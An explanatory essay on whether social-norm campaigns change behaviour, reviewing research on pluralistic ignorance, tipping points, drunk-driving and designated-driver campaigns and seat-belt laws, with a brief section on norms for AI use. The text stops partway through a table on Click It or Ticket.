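# Can Social-Norm Campaigns Shape How Societies Adopt AI?

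## What social norms are and how campaigns try to change them

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect them to. Norms govern many things that laws do not, such as queueing, swearing and how loudly people talk on a train. A norm campaign tries to change behaviour by changing what people think others do or approve of, through advertising, pledges, example or public pressure. Governments, charities and parents' groups have run such campaigns for decades, on issues such as drunk driving and smoking. Some campaigners are now trying the method on artificial intelligence (AI), where people have few settled expectations about, for example, when a child should confide in a chatbot or when a professional should admit to using one.

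In a group of friends who eat out together, each has a belief about how often the others look at their phones during a meal. Psychologists call this a descriptive norm, meaning what people believe most others do. Each friend also has a belief about whether the others mind, which is an injunctive norm, meaning what people believe others approve or disapprove of. The two norms can conflict. The friends may all see one another using phones at every dinner and still believe that everyone finds it rude.

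Other people's behavior affects us even when nobody comments on it. In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. Some drivers saw Cialdini's associate pick up a fast-food bag from the street and put it in a bin. Almost none of the drivers who saw this and noticed the flyer threw it on the street, while over a third of the drivers in the comparison group did. Sunstein argues that a choice depends on the value of the option itself and on how it affects a person's reputation and self-image. Norms work on reputation and self-image, and he compares them to a tax or a subsidy. For example, reading a message is worth as much at dinner as on a bus, but at dinner the reader's friends may think less of her for it.

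Sunstein used the term norm entrepreneur for a person who deliberately sets out to change a norm. He thought such people could sometimes succeed very quickly, because many who obey a norm privately dislike it. The entrepreneur signals her own commitment and builds a coalition, which makes it easier for others to defy the norm. As defiance becomes easier, more people say publicly what they already thought, until those who keep to the old norm face disapproval instead. Sunstein called the growing movement a norm bandwagon and the rapid shift to a new norm a norm cascade, and he gave the end of apartheid and the fall of Communism as examples. But he chose those cases after the event, which leaves out entrepreneurs who tried the same thing and failed.

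### Three ways a campaign can work

Suppose all the friends dislike the phones, but each thinks she is the only one. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one view but wrongly think most others hold another. A campaign can then work just by telling people what the others actually think.

The best-known evidence concerns student drinking. In a 1993 study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students from all four undergraduate years how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. The students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how much their peers agreed with one another. Over time, the men in the study shifted their own attitudes towards the view they wrongly attributed to other students. In an earlier survey by Wesley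 Perkins and Alan Berkowitz, almost two thirds of students chose a moderate statement about drinking as their own view, and fewer than 20% chose one of two more permissive statements. Yet over 60% picked one of those permissive statements as the general attitude on campus.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, went on to test whether correcting the mistake changes behaviour. At Princeton, 452 new students came to one-hour discussions with others from their residential group. The researchers randomly assigned each group either to hear about the misperception and discuss it, or to discuss how to make responsible personal decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misperception reported drinking significantly less. The discussion seems to have worked more by weakening the pressure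 to drink than by lowering students' estimates of how much drinking their peers condoned. The experiment is good but has clear limits. The drinking figures are self-reported and come from a subsample, and there was no untreated control group because university officials thought it wrong to leave some students out. An hour's discussion among people who live together is also much more intensive than a poster.

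A more recent study, *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), tested plain information on a much larger population. It surveyed 8,000 American adults and found that 79% thought people in the US should try to fight global warming, but respondents guessed, on average, that only 61% did. In an experiment within the survey, each person divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and the researchers carried out a random selection of these choices with real money. People who first learned the true figure of 79% gave $16 more, a rise of 6.3%, and the effect was strongest among climate sceptics. The effect is modest and was measured on a single decision in the same survey, so it is weak evidence about whether people would change habits such as flying.

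The method also depends on the actual norm being closer to the campaign's goal than people believe. If most of the friends at the table are happy with the phones, an honest survey will not help the one who isn't. It could even produce a boomerang effect, in which a norm message moves some people towards the behaviour its makers wanted to reduce. Andre and colleagues found no such effect among respondents who had guessed too high.

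Correct beliefs about what others want may not be enough to change a norm either. The friends may all know that everyone would rather talk, yet the first to put her phone away is still left watching the others scroll. This is a coordination problem, in which each person would change if others did but loses by changing alone. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* studies this problem with a laboratory game. A player who follows the existing norm earns 100 points, while a player who switches to the alternative alone earns 20. The group's norm changes only if enough players switch. People in this position already know the alternative is better, but they need some assurance that others will switch too. A campaign can provide it through joint commitment, such as an agreement among the friends to stack their phones in the middle of the table, or a pledge that binds people only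 once a certain number of others have signed.

A campaign can also try to change what people infer about someone from a behaviour. Someone who keeps a phone on the table might seem busy and important, or unable to sit through a meal. Sunstein argues that no individual controls what a behaviour means to others. A single smoker cannot decide whether smoking looks daring or foolish, but many people acting together sometimes can. Trying to make a once ordinary behaviour seem unusual or unacceptable is called denormalisation.

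Sunstein's own example is a set of posters in Harlem subways that turned the Marlboro cowboy into a skeleton giving a black child a light. They carried the words "They used to make us pick it. Now they want us to smoke it." Smoking among African-American teenagers had fallen to about a quarter of its level ten years before, while the rate among white teenagers had barely changed. Sunstein claims only that this private campaign may explain part of the difference. He is right to be careful, since he had no way to separate the posters' effect from other changes in fashion among the same teenagers.

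### Thresholds and tipping points

All three methods assume that a change in some people will spread to others. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models when this happens. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before she will. Granovetter illustrated the model with a riot, but he meant it to cover any choice between two options whose drawbacks depend on how many others choose them, such as whether to join a strike or leave a boring lecture.

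Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one person. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

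In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The share at the next step is then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, the number of people with a threshold of L or lower is always L + 1, one more than have already joined, so somebody is always ready to go next. In the altered crowd exactly one person has a threshold of 1 or lower, and that person is already rioting. Newspapers, Granovetter remarked, would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. For a campaign the awkward implication is that failure does not prove people were hostile. One more person willing to go early would have brought the whole second crowd in.

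Granovetter's example is probably more fragile than real crowds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) kept his set-up but let people occasionally act a little before their threshold or hold back a little after it. This randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because someone eventually acted early where a gap in thresholds would have stopped the spread. Granovetter's result came from arithmetic and theirs from simulation, and neither study measured anyone's threshold.

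Later researchers ran experiments to look for a tipping point, the share of people behaving in a new way beyond which the rest follow without further pressure. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired members at random, showed both the same face and asked each to type a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who pushed a different name, and varied the confederates' share of the group.

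When confederates made up less than 25% of a group, on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. When they made up between 25% and 31%, the majority adopted the new name every time. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and in one pair of groups a single extra confederate separated failure from success. Earlier estimates of the share needed, from simulations and from studies of women in organisations, had ranged from 10% to 40%.

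In that game nobody had a reason to prefer one name to the other. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, a working paper published in a journal in 2021, studied a norm that becomes harmful. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most of them of 20 people. In each round, players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then the rewards switched for one player after another, until all of them would have done better with green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty. The penalty was larger when fewer people in the society shared a player's colour, so the first players to switch to green lost the most.

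The tipping point in this game follows from the payoffs. If b is the extra reward for the preferred colour and p the maximum penalty, it lies at

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

When the society is split evenly, the expected penalty is the same for both colours, so any benefit favours green. The larger the benefit is relative to the penalty, the further the tipping point falls below one half. It is 43% when the benefit is worth 14% of the penalty, and 30% when the benefit is worth 40% of it. The researchers ran six societies in each condition.

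| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | about 40% | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of players' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
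| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers, gives ten rather than nine successes out of twelve for the poll and the public information together. Of the conditions in the experiment, these two most resemble a norm campaign, and most societies changed under them, while none did in the baseline. Every player already knew how fast preferences were shifting, so the two conditions seem to have helped by giving players a shared signal that it was time to change. Faster feedback did little, probably because it showed would-be pioneers how many people were still choosing blue. Most pioneers lost money by going first, even in societies that changed.

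Neither 25% nor any of the other figures can safely be applied to a country. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal. In their model the figure rises with the number of past encounters that people take into account, and in the colour game the researchers could set it at any level by changing the payoffs. No one knows the payoffs for a family deciding about a phone. Players also met at random, whereas people in a country mostly deal with their own relatives, colleagues and neighbours, so a quarter of the population might include nearly everyone in one town and hardly anyone in the next. A country also contains groups who want different things. Andrighetto, Gavrilets and colleagues (2024), in *Social norm change*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, report theoretical work by Charles Efferson and others on such mixed populations. In those models, aiming a campaign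 at the people readiest to change is probably the least effective choice for overall welfare. I think the general pattern, little change for a long time and then possibly a lot, does carry over to any setting where people lose by being out of step.

### Why campaigns are hard to evaluate

To measure a campaign's effect, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. Schroeder and Prentice could do this because they decided which students heard which talk. A national campaign reaches nearly everybody at once, so it leaves no unexposed group for comparison.

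Campaigns also tend to coincide with other influences on behaviour. A government that pays for advertisements against a behaviour often passes a law against it in the same few years, newspapers cover both, and the behaviour may already have been declining. The law may itself change perceived norms, since people treat laws as evidence of what their neighbours approve of. A simple comparison of behaviour before and after a campaign cannot separate the advertisements' effect from the rest.

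In *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) argue that even when an official intervention triggers a change in norms, the intervention is itself a product of changing attitudes and growing social pressure. Campaigns are therefore likely to appear where and when the norm is already changing. Comparing a town that ran a campaign with one that didn't helps only if the norm was changing in the same way in both towns beforehand.

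Tipping points also make failed campaigns harder to interpret. Suppose a campaign raises the committed share of a community from 15% to 21%. If the community behaves like the groups in the naming game, an evaluator will see almost no change in everyone else and may well call the campaign useless, when a slightly larger one would have succeeded. An evaluator can just as easily credit a small final push with the effect of years of earlier work. Measuring the norm itself would help to tell these cases apart, but Andrighetto and colleagues complain that many researchers run norm interventions without knowing what the existing norm is. If nobody asked the friends what they believed about one another before they put their phones in the middle of the table, nobody can say afterwards whether they stopped using them because a belief changed or for some other reason.

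### AI and the time that norms need

How long a society needs to work out rules for a new technology is an old question. *MAIR* (2021), a paper on software for analysing AI regulation, traces it back at least to the sociologist William Ogburn's work of 1950 and treats AI as a new instance of it. AI may differ from earlier technologies because it changes faster than norms usually form. People learn a norm by watching each other, guessing what others expect and seeing what happens to those who ignore it, which takes repeated encounters with more or less the same situation. The task in the naming game stayed the same in every round, but AI systems keep changing. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes users continually adapting to the systems while user feedback, regulation and retraining keep altering them. By the time a school has agreed on what a chatbot may do for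 a pupil's essay, the chatbots pupils use may do different things.

Some evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that norms can lag behind events. Eva Vriens and colleagues, whose work Andrighetto and colleagues summarise, surveyed people about social distancing between June 2021 and February 2022, while the risk from the virus fell and then rose again. The norm only partly followed the risk and recovered with a delay, which made it less useful as a guide to careful behaviour. A virus is a loose analogy for a technology, but the delay arose over months and involved a behaviour that everyone already understood.

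The physicist Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the naming experiment, distinguishes between norms for AI that a formal authority imposes, those that an informal authority imposes, and those that emerge from below without anyone in charge. He considers regulating AI crucial. Norms that emerge from below seem the most vulnerable to the pace of change in AI, because they rely entirely on people having time to observe one another. A campaign might shorten that time, as the poll did in the colour game. How long a norm lasts probably depends largely on how specific it is. An expectation that people say when a machine wrote something can survive several generations of machines, while a list of acceptable uses may be out of date within a year.

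## Drunk driving in the United States

Until the late 1970s, Americans broadly tolerated drunk driving. Every state had a law against it, but judges and juries often treated a drunk driver who killed someone as an unlucky person who had done something many of them also did. In 1978, Doris Aiken founded Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID) in New York State after a drunk driver killed two local teenagers. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a man with earlier drunk-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter. Students Against Driving Drunk (SADD) soon followed in schools. The founders were norm entrepreneurs who tried to change the injunctive norm. They sat through trials, brought victims' families before reporters and legislators, and insisted that a drunk-driving crash was a crime and not an accident.

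Much of their effort went into changing the law. Dang (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tracked five kinds of state law. Two made it an offence in itself to drive at or above a set blood alcohol concentration, first 0.10 grams per decilitre and later 0.08. Another let states suspend the licence of a driver who failed or refused a test. The other two set the drinking age at 21 and a limit of 0.02 for drivers under 21. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the number of these laws in force rose from 36 in 1982 to 204 in 1997 and 245 in 2005, out of a possible 255.

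### The designated driver

By the mid-1980s news coverage had declined and deaths had stopped falling. Jay Winsten, who ran a centre for health communication at Harvard's school of public health, thought the public already agreed with the campaigners. But many people still did not want to give up drinking and the company that went with it, he told the Harvard Gazette in *Life of the party*. In 1988 his centre launched the Harvard Alcohol Project to import the Scandinavian custom in which one member of a group stays sober and drives the others home.

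*Harvard Alcohol Project*, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's own account, describes how the designated-driver idea got onto television. Project staff spent 25 working weeks in Hollywood and met 250 people individually, with introductions from Grant Tinker, a former chairman of NBC. They asked writers for a line or two of dialogue and left the creative decisions to them. Over four years, more than 160 prime-time programmes, including *Cheers*, *Dallas* and *L.A. Law*, had lines or scenes on drinking and driving. The three big networks also broadcast announcements with the same message, using donated airtime that industry estimates valued at over $100 million a year. By 1991, 37% of Americans, and 52% of those under 30, told pollsters they had served as a designated driver. Winsten later said the method stopped working when the old media market disappeared; in 1988, a friend at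 each of three networks was enough to reach 75% of the public.

With a designated driver, only one member of a group gives up drinking for the evening, and the group can rotate the job, whereas "Do not drink" would require everyone to give up something they enjoy every time they go out. The custom also needs very few people to start it, because four friends going to a bar only have to coordinate with each other, whatever the rest of the town does. In the colour game of Andreoni and colleagues, by contrast, the first players to switch lost money because most of their society had not yet switched.

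The campaign also gave people who might otherwise have looked dull or disapproving an accepted excuse to refuse a drink. Winsten's focus groups suggested that people had to see the driver as part of the fun, which led to the slogan "The designated driver is the life of the party."

The Harvard school attributes the campaign's success partly to the lack of any opposing economic interest and to a message that was not against alcohol. Bars could give the driver free soft drinks and still sell beer to everyone else. But this also meant that the campaign did not address drinking itself. NHTSA notes the objection that passengers may drink to excess because somebody else is driving.

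### Deaths after 1988

When the campaign began in late 1988, there were 23,626 alcohol-related traffic deaths a year. By 1994, they had fallen by 30%, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. According to a 2017 Harvard Business School case study, which the Chan School reprints in part, alcohol-related deaths fell by 25% between 1988 and 1992, while other traffic deaths fell by only 5%.

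The comparison with other traffic deaths helps account for safer cars and better roads, which should reduce both kinds of death. But it cannot separate the campaign's effect from that of other measures aimed at drinkers in the same years, including new laws and stricter enforcement. According to the case study, the lack of a control group rules out a definitive judgment. The school itself claims only that the campaign was an important factor among several.

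Dang's yearly figures fit the campaign's dates rather poorly. The share of drivers in fatal crashes with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more fell from 35% in 1982 to 28% in 1988, before the campaign had begun to work. It was still 28% in 1990 and 27% in 1991, after three television seasons featuring designated drivers. It then fell to 20% by 1997, mostly after the main campaign had ended. A norm may take years to change behaviour, so the timing does not rule out an effect.

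In the same figures, the gap between the declines for drunk drivers and for everyone else is also smaller. The number of drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher in fatal crashes fell by about a quarter between 1988 and 1992, which matches Harvard's count of deaths. But the number of other drivers in fatal crashes also fell, by about 13%. Something was making the roads safer for sober people too, and by more than Harvard's figure of 5% suggests.

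The case study presents the national roadside surveys as perhaps the strongest evidence for the campaign. Researchers stopped a sample of drivers on weekend nights and asked them to take a confidential breath test, and about 95% agreed. The share with any alcohol in their breath fell from 25.9% in 1986 to 16.9% in 1996, while the share who called themselves designated drivers rose from 5% to 24.7%. A breath test is much better evidence than a poll answer, but two surveys ten years apart cannot show when the change happened. The drinking age also rose to 21 across the country during the same decade. Some people who called themselves designated drivers in 1996 would probably have driven home sober in 1986 too, without using the term.

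A long-running national survey of American school students also provides some direct evidence about the norm. Patrick O'Malley and Lloyd Johnston, who worked on the survey, found that driving after drinking became less common among final-year students between 1984 and 1997, and that students came to disapprove of it more. They suggested that the change in acceptability among young people may explain most of the fall in behaviour. But they named three possible causes of the new disapproval (MADD, the higher drinking age and the designated driver campaign) and could not tell how much each had contributed.

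### What the laws and the population changed

Dang tried to divide up the whole fall, using federal records of drivers in fatal crashes from 1982 to 2005. The method was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that a driver was at or above 0.08. In simplified form it looks like this:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁(age and sex) + b₂(alcohol consumption) + b₃(laws in force) + b₄(time and place of crash)

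The calculation includes each driver separately, along with the laws in force on the day of the crash. Many drivers have no recorded alcohol test, so the federal database provides ten simulated readings for each missing one, and the margin of error accounts for the variation among them.

Dang then calculated what would have happened if some of these factors had stayed as they were at the end of 1981. If none of them had changed, the expected share would be 0.349 in every year. The table shows how the 1998 figure falls as each factor's actual changes are included.

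| Factors allowed to change | Predicted share in 1998 | Additional fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.349 | |
| Age and sex of drivers | 0.274 | 0.075 |
| Also alcohol consumption | 0.269 | 0.005 |
| Also state laws | 0.214 | 0.055 |

Demographic changes unrelated to any campaign account for 56% of the modelled fall, and laws account for 41%. People born in 1947, at the peak of the baby boom, turned 35 in 1982 and left their heaviest drinking years behind, and the youngest boomers had done the same by 1999. Women, who drink and drive less than men, also increased their average yearly mileage by 59% between 1983 and 1995, compared with 19% for men.

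The split is approximate because a logistic model works with odds, so the size of each step depends on the steps before it. If the laws went in first, their part would rise from 0.055 to roughly 0.065. The order makes little difference to the main point, though. If the estimate for age and sex is about right, the laws and the direct effects of the citizen groups and television together explain at most the remaining 0.06 or so.

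Dang could not measure activism separately, because there were no ready figures on the number of MADD and SADD chapters by state and year. Neither the number of drunk-driving arrests nor the mere presence of police checkpoints correlated significantly with the outcome, so Dang left them out too. Dang accepts that part of the laws' estimated effect comes from the enforcement and publicity that made them effective.

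The omission may be larger than that. Earlier researchers had included a steady downward trend to account for whatever they could not measure. Dang reasonably rejected this because such a trend would predict an endless decline, and the real one stopped in 1997. But without the trend, the model has no variable for a nationwide rise in disapproval. The number of laws in force rose by 168 in the same fifteen years, so the model probably attributes much of the effect of any such rise to the laws.

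Activists also got many of those laws passed. *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving* (Elder, Shults and colleagues, 2004) describes research by Itzhak Yanovitzky and Courtney Bennett on news coverage between 1978 and 1996. More coverage went with fewer alcohol-related crashes, but legislation associated with the coverage accounted for most of the link. If that is right, publicity worked mainly by getting laws passed and only slightly by persuading individual drivers. Dang's 0.055 would then include most of MADD's contribution, and the effect of the laws could not be cleanly separated from the effect of the campaign.

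### Two reviews of advertising campaigns

Smaller campaigns are easier to judge because researchers can compare a city that saw the advertisements with one that did not. Elder and colleagues reviewed such studies published before 2002. They included only studies in which other measures against drunk driving stayed about the same during the campaign or the analysis adjusted for them. Eight studies qualified, and the median fall in alcohol-related crashes was 13%.

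One of the better examples comes from Wichita, Kansas, which ran six months of paid advertisements aimed at young men. The advertisements showed fairly mild consequences of drinking and driving and modelled better behaviour. Serious night-time crashes among people aged 15 to 24 fell by 7%, while in Omaha, the comparison city, they rose by 12%. Kansas City ran the same advertisements as unpaid announcements. Its residents saw them about half as often, and the estimated effect was about half as large, as one would expect if the advertisements were responsible.

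Some of the evidence is weaker. A Vermont study from the 1970s yielded an estimated net fall of 158% in intoxicated drivers, a meaningless figure based on counts as small as nine or ten drivers. Critics of an Australian campaign that showed graphic crash scenes pointed out that police had increased breath testing and the economy had weakened during the same period. Elder and colleagues concede that no single study settles the matter, and that researchers may be more likely to publish successes.

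Eleven years later, Yadav and Kobayashi (2015) added newer research in *A systematic review* and reached a very different estimate. They pooled seven studies and found a relative risk of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.06), meaning that the risk was the same after the campaigns as before them.

The two reviews disagree less than they appear to, since both include the Wichita, Australian and Arizona campaigns. Much of the difference comes from which studies they included and how they counted. Three of the seven studies that Yadav and Kobayashi pooled covered campaigns that ran alongside extra police enforcement, and didn't separate the effects of the two. Elder and colleagues had excluded such studies, and Yadav and Kobayashi rated all three as low in quality. In the studies that isolated the advertising, Yadav and Kobayashi found a median fall of 15.1%, close to the earlier review's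 13%.

Their pooled calculation also compares the periods before and after each campaign, so it seems to make no use of cities like Omaha. To put different studies on one scale, they divided one count of crashes or deaths by another, and two of these ratios could easily fail to show a success. For a Maryland campaign, they divided fatal alcohol-related crashes by all alcohol-related crashes. For a national one, they divided deaths involving drunk young men by all alcohol-related deaths. A campaign that cut every kind of drunk driving by a fifth would leave both ratios unchanged.

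Yadav and Kobayashi attribute their result to differences among the studies and call for better ones, rather than concluding that advertising has no effect. The 1.00 is therefore weak evidence of failure, and the 13% is the better estimate for campaigns like those in the first review. But those campaigns were unusual. Most had paid airtime, at least five of the eight studies involved some testing of the messages beforehand, and the campaigns generally ran in places where the police already enforced the law strictly. Elder and colleagues warn that their findings do not extend to cheaper campaigns, and they suspect that the many campaigns with donated airtime and little preparation had no effect. One Californian campaign for moderate drinking did not test its messages beforehand, and over a third of the people surveyed thought its advertisements were promoting alcohol.

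The 13% estimate also combines different kinds of campaigns, so it does not isolate the effect of norm campaigns. Three of the eight studies covered advertisements about police and penalties, which work at least partly through fear of arrest, and the other five covered advertisements about social and health consequences. Elder and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups. Differences between audiences may matter more. One study in the later review, of New Zealand's frightening road-safety advertisements, found fewer fatal crashes among young women and middle-aged men but no effect on men aged 15 to 34, the main target.

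### Whether designated drivers stay sober

Neither review tested the Harvard campaign. In a separate review for the Community Guide, a US programme that assesses public health measures, Ditter, Elder and colleagues (2005) examined efforts to promote designated drivers. Their paper, *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Programs for Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, judged the evidence insufficient to recommend such efforts. They found one acceptable study of a mass campaign, from Australia. The share of people who said they always chose a designated driver rose by 13 percentage points, but the share who reported driving drunk or riding with a drunk driver did not change significantly.

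Seven other studies examined bars that offered designated drivers free drinks, food or entry. The median increase was 0.9 designated drivers per bar per night. County Health Rankings rates public health measures. Its *Designated driver promotion programs* includes later studies and still rates the evidence as insufficient.

The Australian result shows how a norm can spread without its intended effect. People who always choose a driver may be those who seldom drove drunk anyway, and the chosen driver may drink. Ditter and colleagues note that some definitions require the driver to abstain, while others only require the driver to stay under the legal limit. In practice, some groups pick whoever is least drunk at the end of the night.

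For *Breath alcohol concentrations of designated drivers* (2013), researchers interviewed 1,071 people in the bar district of a college town in the south-eastern United States. Of the 165 designated drivers, about 40% had been drinking. On breath tests, 17% of the designated drivers had alcohol concentrations between 0.02 and 0.05, and another 18% were at 0.05 or higher, which the researchers treated as impaired. Heavier drinkers were more likely to serve as designated drivers while impaired.

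Designated drivers did better in the 1996 national roadside survey, where about two thirds had no alcohol in their breath and 95% were below 0.08. A nationwide sample of people already on the road is a fairer test than one college district at closing time. NHTSA notes that designated drivers in later roadside surveys were more likely to have drunk than drivers in general, but this is partly because most other drivers had not just left a bar. A more useful comparison would be with what the same group of friends would have done without a designated driver, which none of these surveys can show.

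### The plateau

NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) reports that 11,904 people in the United States died in 2024 in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher. They made up 30% of all traffic deaths, down from 48% in 1982, according to the National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. The number has fallen for three years in a row, but according to MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024*, it is still 17% higher than in 2019. Harvard's older totals, such as 23,626 for 1988, are not directly comparable because they cover a wider category of "alcohol-related" deaths.

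Most of the improvement came before the end of the 1990s. The share of drivers in fatal crashes with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or higher was 20% in 1997, stayed at 20% or 21% every year until 2005, and was 20% again in 2024. Dang argues that this plateau does not mean the laws stopped working. By 1997 most states had adopted most of them, the baby boomers had aged, and women made up half of licensed drivers, so little was left to push the figure down further. On this view, the laws keep drunk driving at its lower level, and their effect would be visible only if a state repealed them.

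The use of designated drivers kept growing through the same years. In 1993, 54% of Americans aged 21 to 29 said they had been a designated driver in the past year, and in 2008, 72% of those aged 21 to 24 said so. If designated drivers had been a main cause of the earlier decline, their wider use should have brought some further decline. It may have prevented a rise instead, but no one has shown that.

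According to the Harvard case study, most of the progress came from social drinkers, while problem drinkers resisted change and still do. In 2024, 68% of the deaths in drunk-driving crashes involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.15 or higher, nearly twice the legal limit in most states. A norm that relies on friends choosing a driver can do little for someone who drinks alone. The courts do not catch most of these drivers in advance either. Only 6% of the drunk drivers in the fatal crashes of 2024 had a recorded conviction for drunk driving in the previous five years.

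## Seat belts and the effect of laws on norms

American campaigns against drunk driving ran alongside new laws, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Seat belts are an easier case because campaigners spent years asking Americans to wear them before any state required it. Federal rules had required belts in all new cars since 1968. Yet Bigelow's 1979 report for NHTSA, *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts*, reported that only about 14% of people in front seats wore them, a lower share than in earlier years.

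### Advertising without a law

The best test of persuasion alone is a 1974 study in the *American Journal of Public Health* by Leon Robertson and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They used a cable television system designed for market research, with two separate cables that let advertisers show a commercial to one set of households and not the other. For nine months, about 6,400 households on one cable received six seat belt commercials, while about 7,400 on the other did not.

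Observers at 14 places in the area noted whether passing drivers wore belts and wrote down their number plates. The researchers then used registration records to work out which cable, if any, served each driver's home. Drivers from homes that received the commercials were no more likely to wear a belt than other drivers. Because the observers watched drivers without their knowledge, the result does not depend on what drivers said about their own belt use.

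The experiment could have missed a habit that the commercials started and that then spread from neighbour to neighbour, because drivers on both cables would have picked it up and the comparison would have shown no difference. But *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (Fleischer, 1972) studied ordinary radio and television announcements, which everyone in an area could receive. It too found little effect on belt use or on attitudes to it, after 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews.

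Belt campaigners also lacked the advantage that Schroeder and Prentice had at Princeton, where students disliked heavy drinking more than their friends realised. If campaigners had reported belt use honestly, they would have had to tell drivers that about six in seven people did not wear one.

Persuasion can work better in other circumstances. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, recruited 218 young American adults who did not always wear a seat belt. After six weeks of automated text messages, 41% said they always wore one, compared with 20% of a control group. But these were self-reports over a short period, and by 2022 belts were compulsory almost everywhere in the United States and about nine in ten people wore them. Unlike the commercials of the 1970s, the messages could appeal to an existing norm.

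### Compulsory belts

In December 1970, the Australian state of Victoria became the first place in the world to make seat belt use compulsory. A Melbourne newspaper had just run a campaign about road deaths, which probably helped to get the law passed, as publicity did with drunk driving laws in America. Roughly a quarter of Melbourne drivers wore belts before the law, and about three quarters did a year or so later.

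Britain advertised seat belts on television through the 1970s with the slogan "Clunk Click Every Trip", and by 1982 about 40% of people in front seats wore them. Belts became compulsory at the end of January 1983, and within weeks the rate was above 90%. The advertising may explain part of the 40%, and perhaps how readily the rest obeyed the law. The advertisements had reached every region by then, so nobody can say how well the law would have worked without them.

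Passing a law is not always enough to get people to wear seat belts. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Background Manual On The Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978), less than 1% of people wore belts under Japan's law, which carried no penalty at the time. The manual also describes a 1977 US government hearing at which Gordon Trinca, an Australian surgeon, pointed out that no country had high belt use without a compulsory law.

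At the same hearing, Kathleen Sheekey of the Consumer Federation of America warned that such laws were unlikely in the United States, because state legislators and their voters saw them as an outrageous intrusion. GAO (1983), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, described a federal belt programme that still consisted of education and incentives. Carmakers, however, wanted belt laws, partly because they hoped to avoid installing airbags. In 1984 the federal government offered to drop its requirement for automatic restraints, such as airbags, if states with two thirds of the population made wearing belts compulsory, and the industry lobbied for the laws.

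New York became the first state to require seat belts in December 1984. About 16% of people there wore belts before the law. The rate rose to nearly 60% when police began fining people in January 1985, then fell below 50% within the year. Other states saw a similar jump followed by a partial decline.

Nationally, belt use rose from 14% in 1983 to 66% in 1993, by which time almost every state had a law. It then rose by only about a point a year, to 73% in 2001. The 1993 figure was probably too high. *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*, by Polson, Werth and Enriquez, reports that the first nationally representative roadside survey found 58% in 1994. Even so, belt use rose about fourfold in a decade, after years of persuasion had achieved almost nothing. American legislators also acted while most of their voters still drove unbelted, so the laws did not simply formalize an existing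 habit.

### Click It or Ticket

The drop after the first few months suggests that people had expected more fines than they saw. High-visibility enforcement tries to solve this problem. Police carry out many checks within a few weeks and publicise them beforehand, so that drivers overestimate, or at least notice, the chance of a fine. The best-known American example is Click It or Ticket, which began in North Carolina in 1993 and later spread across the country.

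*Evaluation of Click It or Ticket Model Programs* (Solomon, Ulmer and Preusser, 2002) compared seat belt campaigns in 18 states in May 2002. Police ticketed unbelted drivers in every state, but the states spent different amounts advertising the checks. Observers recorded belt use on the roads before and after the campaigns.

| Group | Advertising spending per resident | Belt use before | Belt use after | Change in points |
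|---|---|---|---|---|
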